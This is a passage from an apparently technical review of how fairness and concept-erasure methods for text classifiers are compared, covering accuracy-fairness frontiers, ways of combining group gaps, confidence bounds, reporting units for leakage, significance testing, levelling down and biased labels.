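Plotting accuracy against fairness for every setting avoids the need to choose one. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. If accuracy may fall by up to five points, the diverse adversaries' model has 80.4% accuracy and 64.7% fairness, while the label-aware adversary's has 79.9% and 61.1%. The label-aware adversary's model is worse on both measures, so it is not on their joint frontier.

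If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better whatever the user's priorities. These two curves cross, so the choice depends on those priorities. When fairness has to rise by at least ten points, the label-aware adversary is better on both measures, with 70.0% accuracy and 75.0% fairness against the other method's 69.7% and 73.2%.

Distance turns this comparison into a single number. Improving on one measure without losing on the other always moves a model closer to the ideal point, so the closest model is always on the frontier. But distance weights a point of accuracy the same as a point of fairness, which an employer or a job applicant might not agree with. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes no preference between the two, and suggest weights for users who have one.

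The ranking also depends on the position of the ideal point. No method here exceeded 82% accuracy by more than a rounding error, so 82% is arguably a better target than 100%, and Han and colleagues call it a sensible choice for model selection. For the models in the table's first row, using 82% reduces the distances to 23.8 for the single adversary, 24.5 for the label-aware adversary and 24.8 for the diverse adversaries. With the same classifiers, the single adversary moves from third place to first.

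### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues propose comparing methods without selecting a model, by measuring the area under each method's whole frontier. Higher is better, and the diverse adversaries score 44.5, the label-aware adversary 44.0, the single adversary 43.6 and INLP 39.8. Moving the ideal point does not change this ranking, because it adds the same region to every method's area.

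The diverse adversaries' lead of 0.5 is small, equivalent to a gain of less than half a point in both accuracy and fairness. Raising a whole curve by one point on both measures adds a strip along its entire length. For a curve enclosing an area of 44.5, that strip would add at least 1.3. Han and colleagues equate a one-point gain on both measures with an increase of 0.01 on this scale, but that is only the area of a square with one-point sides.

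The area under the curve also includes models nobody would use. INLP's score includes the part of its curve that ends at the "professor" classifier, and a method that performs well only at 40% accuracy can narrow the gap with one that performs well at 80%.

Han and colleagues address this with a partial area, which counts only the part of the curve that meets a condition, such as accuracy above 49%. A hospital or employer could set this limit from its own requirements before seeing any results. But when two curves cross, moving the limit can change which method has the larger area, so a researcher who sets it after seeing the curves has as much freedom as one who picks a single model.

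### Combining the gaps

Every fairness score above depends on how the experimenters combined the gaps, first across groups within an occupation and then across occupations. Many of the usual choices are cases of the generalised mean:

M(p) = [(1/n) × Σ vᵢᵖ]^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and the root mean square at p = 2. As p grows, the largest value counts for more and the result approaches the maximum. A very negative p gives a result close to the minimum.

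Suppose one classifier has TPR gaps of 10 points in each of two occupations, and another has gaps of 2 and 16 points. The second is fairer by the average gap (9 against 10), but the first is fairer by the root mean square (10 against 11.4) and by the maximum (10 against 16).

In the tweet experiments with 80% skew, three ordinary adversaries left a TPR gap of 12.0 points for the positive class and 31.8 for the negative class, while one adversary left gaps of 13.0 and 28.6. Three adversaries are therefore fairer if only the positive class counts, as in many studies with two classes, but the root mean square of the two gaps is lower with one adversary (22.2 against 24.0).

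Experimenters also choose which measures to combine. A classifier that recognises 60% of surgeons in both groups has no gap, but one that recognises 70% in one group and 85% in the other serves both groups better. The second classifier ranks higher under a rule based on the worst-off group's score. Using ratios instead of differences can change the order again, because rates of 5% and 10% are only five points apart but differ by a factor of two.

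Even the choice between adding and averaging gaps can change a ranking by distance. Han and colleagues added the gaps of the four groups within each occupation. Averaging them would divide every overall gap by four and leave accuracy on its old scale. INLP would then move from last place to first among the models in the table's first row, with a distance of 20.8 against 30.8 for the label-aware adversary. If every method used whichever of its models in the table scored best on the new scale, INLP would still lead, but only by 20.8 to 21.1.

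### A checklist and a toolkit

Han and colleagues ask researchers to report five things:

- how the label and the protected attribute are distributed together, and how many examples each combination has;
- the measure of performance, such as TPR;
- whether the calculation uses scores, gaps or ratios;
- how it combines groups, and why;
- how it combines classes, and why.

They also recommend publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often the classifier gave each answer for each true label. For four groups and 28 occupations, this takes 4 × 28² = 3,136 numbers, far fewer than the number of test biographies. Readers could then calculate accuracy and almost any group fairness measure. But confusion matrices don't measure leakage from the representation, so a study of erasure would also have to publish its attackers' results.

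*FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a free Python library with 14 methods, the tweet and biography datasets, linear and neural attackers, and tools for drawing frontiers. By default, the library selects the model with the shortest distance, but users can set minimum levels of accuracy and fairness or supply their own rule.

An earlier version of the paper, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, applies such minimum levels to the biographies labelled for gender alone. With accuracy of at least 70%, INLP reached a fairness of about 95% and the contrastive method about 89%. With fairness of at least 96%, the contrastive method was more accurate, at about 53% compared with about 49% for INLP.

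In the toolkit's experiments, some old methods did much better with more careful tuning and model selection. On the skewed tweets, INLP's distance was 15.9 points lower than in its earlier published result. After retuning, all eight fairness methods in the comparison were within about four points of one another, so INLP's improvement was roughly four times as large as the gap between the best and worst methods.

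The earlier result appears to come from the 2021 study of diverse adversaries, since that study's figures reproduce the reported improvement exactly. In that study, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy by about three points. In the toolkit's experiments, it raised accuracy by one point and left less than half the TPR gap. The three-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how much INLP has to reduce accuracy. The toolkit's figure also calls for some caution because it comes from a single run, and Shen and colleagues explain that the random seed strongly affects what INLP achieves after a given number of rounds.

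### Confidence bounds on a curve

A whole curve can still mislead if it comes from one small test set. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) evaluated the same trained model on two samples of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. One curve looked clearly worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%. A reader who thought the curves came from different methods would have preferred one method because of sampling differences alone.

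Taufiq and colleagues therefore estimate a range for the best achievable curve, meaning the smallest unfairness that any classifier of a given type can have at each level of accuracy. They first train a single network that takes the strength λ as an extra input. Training draws λ at random and minimises

classification loss + λ × fairness loss

so the network learns to behave like a different classifier for each λ. The user can then trace the whole curve by changing the input, much as with the hypernetwork for toxic comments. Training took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 models that an ordinary curve required.

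The next step uses calibration data, which the network has not seen in training. For n examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy lies within

√[ln(2/α) / 2n]

of the measured accuracy. At 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.4 for 10,000. A similar calculation gives a range for the unfairness.

Suppose these ranges show that a classifier has at least 70% accuracy and a parity gap of at most five points, each with 97.5% confidence. Then, with at least 95% confidence, the smallest achievable gap at 70% accuracy is no more than five points, because this classifier achieves both. This upper bound holds even if training went badly, although it may then be far above the smallest achievable gap.

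A lower bound is harder to justify because a better classifier may exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues separately train extra models, usually two, and check whether any beats the main network. If one does, they lower the bound by the largest difference they find. They prove that, under certain conditions, the network's shortfall from the best classifier shrinks as the training set grows. With limited data, however, the lower bound depends on how good the extra models are.

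Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on census incomes, COMPAS, celebrity photographs and toxic comments. Across all four datasets, 45% of the results from adversarial training were worse than the upper bound, so sampling error is unlikely to explain them. Only 2% of the results from models trained separately with a fairness penalty were that bad. Near-zero unfairness was possible at higher accuracies on the toxic comments than on COMPAS, and the researchers argue against setting one fairness limit for every dataset.

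The method needs calibration data that is separate from the training data. In its main version, this data must also be labelled with the protected attribute. The smallest group determines how useful the bounds are. In the biographies, a test set of about 98,000 people is enough to estimate overall accuracy to within 0.4 points. But it would include only about 35 female rappers, so Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 46 points in either direction for the TPR gap among rappers. Other formulas give narrower ranges, but the ranges are still wide with so little data. The method also covers only tasks with two classes, so it would need to be extended to handle 28 occupations.

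### Practice in recent erasure studies

Studies of erasure more often plot accuracy against leakage than against fairness, but they face the same selection problem. Akbari and colleagues object to judging methods only by their final stage, and they report that Obliviator keeps more main-task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of leakage. If so, Obliviator's curve lies above the others throughout, and any reasonable rule would select it. That conclusion depends on how well Akbari and colleagues tuned the earlier methods, as the toolkit's INLP results show.

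Simai and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each strength and compare accuracy at roughly equal leakage, which amounts to setting a limit on leakage and choosing the most accurate model. However, they plot each single-step method as one point. This may disadvantage FaRM, because its results also vary with training length.

In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments on the biographies, LEOPARD balanced gender leakage and occupation accuracy about as well as the earlier methods when it kept 10 dimensions, or 50 in the version that starts with LEACE. FaRM and KRaM hid gender better when leakage was measured by description length instead of attacker accuracy, but they lost more occupation accuracy. The ranking therefore depends on the leakage measure as well as the strength of the erasure.

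*MUtE* (2026) also plots attacker accuracy against main-task accuracy and compares its method with five earlier ones. Its attackers are all neural networks from a standard software library, so they could miss information that a support vector machine would find. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information a representation can keep once a concept is completely removed. This limit is a reference point for one end of the curve, but it is measured in information rather than accuracy on a particular task.

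Confidence bounds like those of Taufiq and colleagues would be harder to obtain for leakage. Their upper bound relies on measuring a classifier's unfairness directly, whereas one attacker's accuracy gives only a lower bound on leakage. More test data would make the estimate of that accuracy more precise, but it would not rule out a stronger attacker.

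## How to read a small accuracy drop beside a large fall in leakage

Reports of erasure methods often pair a small loss in main-task accuracy with a large fall in leakage. On the balanced tweets, for example, adversarial training lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points, from 67.4% to 64.7%, and the attacker's accuracy on race by 8.5 points, from 64.5% to 56.0%. How favorable this trade-off looks depends on the unit used to measure the two drops.

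### One result in four units

| Unit | Sentiment, before | After | Race, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 67.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Points above chance | 17.4 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| Minimum information (bits per tweet) | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.010 |
| Mistakes per million tweets | 326,000 | 353,000 | 355,000 | 440,000 |

The classifier lost about 16% of its margin above chance, and the attacker lost about 59%. Suppose an engineer instead replaced a random 16% of the vectors with vectors from other tweets. Both margins would shrink by 16%, so sentiment accuracy would again be about 64.7%, but the attacker would still reach about 62%. Adversarial training reduced leakage much more for the same loss of accuracy. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes an earlier benchmark, Fairea, that similarly changes a model's outputs at random and treats the result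 as the worst trade-off a fairness method should produce.

The third row comes from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory. If some classifier predicts a label with accuracy a, the vector must contain at least a certain amount of information about that label. For two equally common labels, the minimum is

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The minimum information about a balanced binary label implied by an accuracy of a is zero bits at 50% and one bit at 100%. Near chance it is roughly 2.9 × (a − ½)², so halving the margin over chance cuts the minimum to a quarter. The minimum therefore fell by 83% for leakage and by 29% for sentiment. The actual amounts may be higher, so these falls do not show how much information the method removed.

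Measuring leakage in bits is useful when considering an attacker who has many texts by one person. A hundredth of a bit is almost nothing, and a guess that is right 56% of the time is weak evidence about one tweet. But if the attacker's mistakes were independent from tweet to tweet, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same author would be right about 89% of the time. Real mistakes about one author are probably correlated, which would make the vote less accurate, but the small amount of information left in each vector can still matter for privacy.

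The last row is the most useful for someone who knows what a mistake costs. The new classifier makes 27,000 more mistakes per million tweets than the old one, an increase of 8%. This is a net increase, since the new classifier also gets some tweets right that the old one got wrong. Both figures apply only if the tweets in use have the same mix of dialect and sentiment as the test set.

The attacker lost more than the classifier in all four units, but that agreement is partly luck, and in other results the units disagree. When Elazar and Goldberg hid age from the mention classifier, mention accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.5% and the attacker's accuracy fell from 59.4% to 57.3%. The losses are almost equal in percentage points, but the attacker lost 22% of its margin over chance and the classifier lost 9%. In bits, the classifier lost about three times as much as the attacker (0.033 against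 0.010). The same result can therefore look good or bad depending on which unit is reported.

No way of weighing lost accuracy against reduced leakage is neutral, because classification errors and leaks harm different people in different ways. A misread tweet might make a company's market research slightly less accurate, while a correct guess about someone's race might expose that person to discrimination. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) make a similar point about cancer screening, where a designer can catch more cancers by accepting more false alarms, but there is "no objective tipping point between recall and accuracy". In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should judge such trade-offs by their consequences in a particular setting, not by a formal criterion. For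 erasure, that means deciding what an extra classification error and an extra correct guess about someone's demographics would each do before looking at the ratio of accuracy lost to leakage removed.

### Is the drop real?

Elazar and Goldberg measured these accuracies on 10,000 tweets, and another 10,000 would have given slightly different figures. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is

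√[a(1 − a)/n]

The standard error of each sentiment accuracy is just under half a point. If the two figures came from separate samples, their difference would have a standard error of 0.67 points. The 2.7-point drop is four times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 4.0 points.

In the other race experiment, mention accuracy rose by 0.3 points, which is about half a standard error. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.4.

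Because both classifiers label the same tweets, a paired test can be more precise. It uses only the b tweets that the original classifier alone gets right and the c tweets that the new classifier alone gets right. For sentiment, b − c is 270. If the intervention made no difference, each of these tweets would be equally likely to favour either classifier, and the standard error of b − c would be √(b + c). If b + c were 1,500, the standard error would be about 39 tweets, and the drop would be about seven times that.

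The 0.3-point gain, which amounts to 30 of the 10,000 tweets, would probably not be significant even in a paired test. It would be significant at the usual 5% level only if there were fewer than about 235 tweets that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. Two separately trained networks with about 81% accuracy would normally differ on many more.

Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs. A neural network starts from random weights, so a second run can score a point higher or lower on the same test set. Elazar and Goldberg tried 13 adversary settings in which the sentiment classifier learned its task, and its accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 66.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Some of that spread comes from the settings and some from chance. All 13 figures are below the original 67.4%, which is good evidence that the adversary lowers accuracy.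 But every comparison uses the same single run of the original classifier, so if that run scored high by chance, all 13 comparisons overstate the drop. Training both versions several times would separate the adversary's effect from chance.

A paper may instead report "no significant drop" in accuracy, which can simply mean that the test set was too small to detect one. With 1,000 test tweets rather than 10,000, an unpaired test would detect a true drop from 67.4% to 64.7% only about a quarter of the time.

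To show that an accuracy loss is negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be tolerable, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make almost any result pass. With a margin of one point, the mention result would pass, because the largest loss in its interval is 0.8 points. With a margin of half a point, it would fail, even though the measured accuracy went up. The sentiment result would fail with either margin.

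### The fall in leakage may shrink later

The measured drop in accuracy also holds up better under further testing than the measured fall in leakage. Accuracy is what matters to someone who plans to use this sentiment classifier, and more test data will only make the estimate more precise. The leakage figure is a lower bound, so a better attacker can raise it but a worse one cannot lower it.

This has already happened in the worked example, where the attacker's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg don't report the unprotected encoder's leakage on those tweets. If it was still 64.5%, the classifier's 2.7-point accuracy loss came with a 4.8-point fall in leakage instead of 8.5, and the attacker's margin over chance shrank by a third instead of 59%.

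Better attackers can raise the "before" figure too. A network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9% accuracy, so the tweets contain more information about race than the first attacker found in the vectors. The true fall in leakage could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one. For privacy, the amount of leakage left after the intervention matters more than the size of the fall, and the published figure is the lowest estimate of it the experiment allows.

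### Knowing when to abstain

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a classifier was when it made its mistakes, which matters when a system passes its least certain cases to a person. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) tested whether fairness methods make a classifier's uncertainty less useful for identifying likely mistakes. They fine-tuned BERT on biographies from nine common occupations and applied seven methods. Some suppress gender information, and others rebalance the training data or change the loss.

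The researchers computed an uncertainty score for each test biography, ranked the biographies from most to least certain, and calculated the error rate among the most certain 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The area under the curve of these error rates is small if the mistakes are concentrated among the uncertain cases. The table shows results for a test set with the same link between gender and occupation as the training data, averaged over five runs.

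| Method | Accuracy | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 369 ± 17 |
| Balancing gender within each occupation | 88.9 | 464 ± 78 |
| One adversary | 89.4 | 408 ± 13 |
| Linear projection (INLP) | 89.5 | 386 ± 26 |
| Equal weight for every gender and occupation | 89.5 | 377 ± 22 |

Balancing gender within each occupation lowered accuracy by 0.8 points but increased the area by 26%. The areas appear to be sums over the roughly 25,000 test biographies. If so, the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all cut-offs, rose from about 1.5% to 1.9%.

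Kuzmin and colleagues compare the rise in area with a relative fall in accuracy of only 0.9%, which exaggerates the contrast. Mistakes rose from 10.3% to 11.1%, a relative increase of 8%, and extra mistakes enlarge the area however they are ranked. Even if the uncertainty score had ranked every mistake last, the area would have grown by about 16%. The rest of the increase suggests that the score also became worse at identifying mistakes, but the runs varied so much that the size of this effect is uncertain. The same calculation gives an unavoidable increase of 6% for the adversary, compared with a measured 11%, and 4% for INLP, close to the measured 5%.

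The effect also depends on the test data. In a similar experiment on tweets, balancing the dialects within each sentiment class increased the area by 36% on skewed test data. On balanced test data, where dialect does not help predict sentiment, the same balancing reduced the area by 27% and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.4%.

Passing uncertain cases to people can change which method is fairest. On the biographies, penalizing differences between men's and women's losses was about as fair as other methods when the classifier decided every case. When people decided the least certain 15% of cases, it was less fair than using no fairness intervention.

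Some methods also made it harder to recognise texts unlike the training data. Kuzmin and colleagues mixed tweets with film reviews, news posts and other material, and used the classifier's highest class probability to tell the tweets from the rest. Without any intervention, the classifier was less confident about a randomly chosen outside text than about a randomly chosen tweet 77% of the time. After INLP, this fell to 60%. A different score, based on where the training vectors lie, stayed at about 95%, so a user could avoid most of this damage by using that score instead.

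### Levelling down and losses in rare classes

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" for methods that worsen results for some groups without helping the others. In their main example, a screening system misses more cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A designer first improves detection for Black patients until further gains would cause too many false alarms. The designer could then close the rest of the gap only by making the system miss more cancers in white patients, which would help nobody.

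A classifier's least certain predictions are often wrong, so changing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Equalising two groups' recognition rates with the least accuracy loss therefore means changing uncertain predictions in both groups, to raise the worse-served group's rate and lower the better-served group's. Closing the gap by raising the worse-served group's rate alone would mean overriding predictions the classifier is more certain of, which would reduce accuracy more. Of two methods that close the same gap, the one with the smaller accuracy loss may be the one that lowered the better-served group's rate more.

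Kuzmin and colleagues publish recognition rates for men and women in each occupation, so readers can check. The next table shows these rates for one occupation, measured on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. It is unclear which occupation this is because the labels in the published results appear to be out of order.

| Method | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap | Overall accuracy |
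|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 53.0 | 23.6 | 89.1 |
| Balancing gender within each occupation | 70.0 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 88.7 |
| Penalty on differences in loss | 62.9 | 45.5 | 17.4 | 88.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 89.1 |
| Equal weight for every gender and occupation | 78.1 | 58.8 | 19.3 | 89.2 |

Balancing within each occupation left the smallest gap of the four methods, but by recognising fewer men, while women gained almost nothing. The penalty made the classifier worse for both groups, by 13.7 points for men and 7.5 for women, yet overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points and the overall fairness score improved. The penalty's results also varied a lot between runs, by 8.7 points for men and 6.2 for women. Giving every combination of gender and occupation equal weight left the largest gap, but it was the only method that improved recognition for both men and women.

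A loss for the better-served group sometimes comes with a gain for the other group. On balanced tweets, equal weighting lowered recognition of sad tweets in Standard American English from 92.4% to 88.8% and raised it for sad tweets in African-American English from 48.5% to 69.3%. The dialect shortcut had helped the first group and hurt the second, so removing it was bound to affect both.

Levelling down occurs with more than one method. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) compares several methods by the share of true cases they recognise, and each of them levelled down on at least one dataset. INLP did so on Twitter hate speech, yet it scored as fairer than no intervention on one widely used fairness measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by recognising fewer true cases in every group.

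The problem has also appeared outside classification experiments. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements as part of a legal settlement, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the change with real ads. The change reduced differences between groups on the settlement's measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

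Losses in rare classes are just as easy to miss. Rappers make up 0.35% of the full collection of biographies, so a classifier that recognised every rapper before an intervention and none afterwards would lose only about a third of a percentage point of overall accuracy. This is roughly as large as the change in accuracy on the mention task that counted as noise on 10,000 tweets.

Reporting both groups' rates for each class would expose such losses, and *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (2023) plots the change in recognition for men and women in every profession. Another remedy is to change the objective. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of equal rates. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) studies a related rule that puts the worst-off group first. In its model, giving more weight to this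 rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas aiming for equality can mean accepting fewer people from the better-off group.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these figures measure accuracy against the labels, as if the labels were correct. Some researchers object that if the labels are biased, part of the original accuracy had no value. Suppose two groups write 500 comments each, half of them toxic, and annotators wrongly mark 50 of the second group's harmless comments as toxic. A classifier that reproduces the annotators' judgements scores 100%, and one that judges every comment correctly scores 95%. Replacing the first classifier with the second would lower measured accuracy by five points even though it would remove every mistake.

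*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false because both are measured on data that researchers already assume to be biased. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that there is always some ideal distribution of data on which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. But the correct labels for a particular dataset may not follow that distribution.

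Testing the objection requires two sets of labels for the same people, one less biased than the other. Defrance and colleagues used data on 856 school pupils that included both their actual results and other people's guesses about them. They trained classifiers on the guesses, using fairness methods from a benchmark of ten. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is direct evidence that biased labels can make a gain in accuracy look like a loss. However, it comes from one small dataset of tables, not text, and Defrance and colleagues accept that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

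Erasure does not necessarily help when labels are biased. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, tested this on five collections of medical images. They corrupted some of one group's training labels, left the test labels alone, and trained classifiers with and without an adversary to remove group information. The adversary should have had an advantage, because the test set lacked the link between group and label found in the training data. It provided little benefit, and it did real damage where the protected attribute was hard to detect in the images. It helped the disadvantaged group only when the researchers corrupted the images instead of the labels, and only for attributes that were easy to detect.

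Jones and colleagues also prove that, for ideal classifiers, removing useful demographic information must lower performance when the training and test data come from the same distribution. If the attribute helped to predict the labels in training, it also helps in testing. With an ordinary random split, measured performance therefore falls whether the attribute was informative about the truth or only about the annotators' prejudices, and readers cannot tell which from the size of the loss.

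According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers often acknowledge that their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) finds that research on the trade-off has examined its fairness measures much more closely than its accuracy measure. As an example of wrong labels, it describes loan applicants who should have received loans but were deliberately recorded as likely to default.

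The sentiment labels come from the emojis that the tweets' writers used, so they don't reflect any annotator's prejudice, but they are still unreliable. Elazar and Goldberg read through the classifier's mistakes and found that many of the tweets were ambiguous. Random errors in the labels make a drop in accuracy look too small. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, every difference in accuracy would shrink by a fifth, and the measured drop of 2.7 points would correspond to a true drop of about 3.4. If the two groups use the same emojis differently, the errors are not random and could bias the estimate in either direction. Readers familiar with both dialects could relabel a few thousand test tweets, without seeing the emojis or the predictions, to show how the 2.7-point estimate should be corrected.
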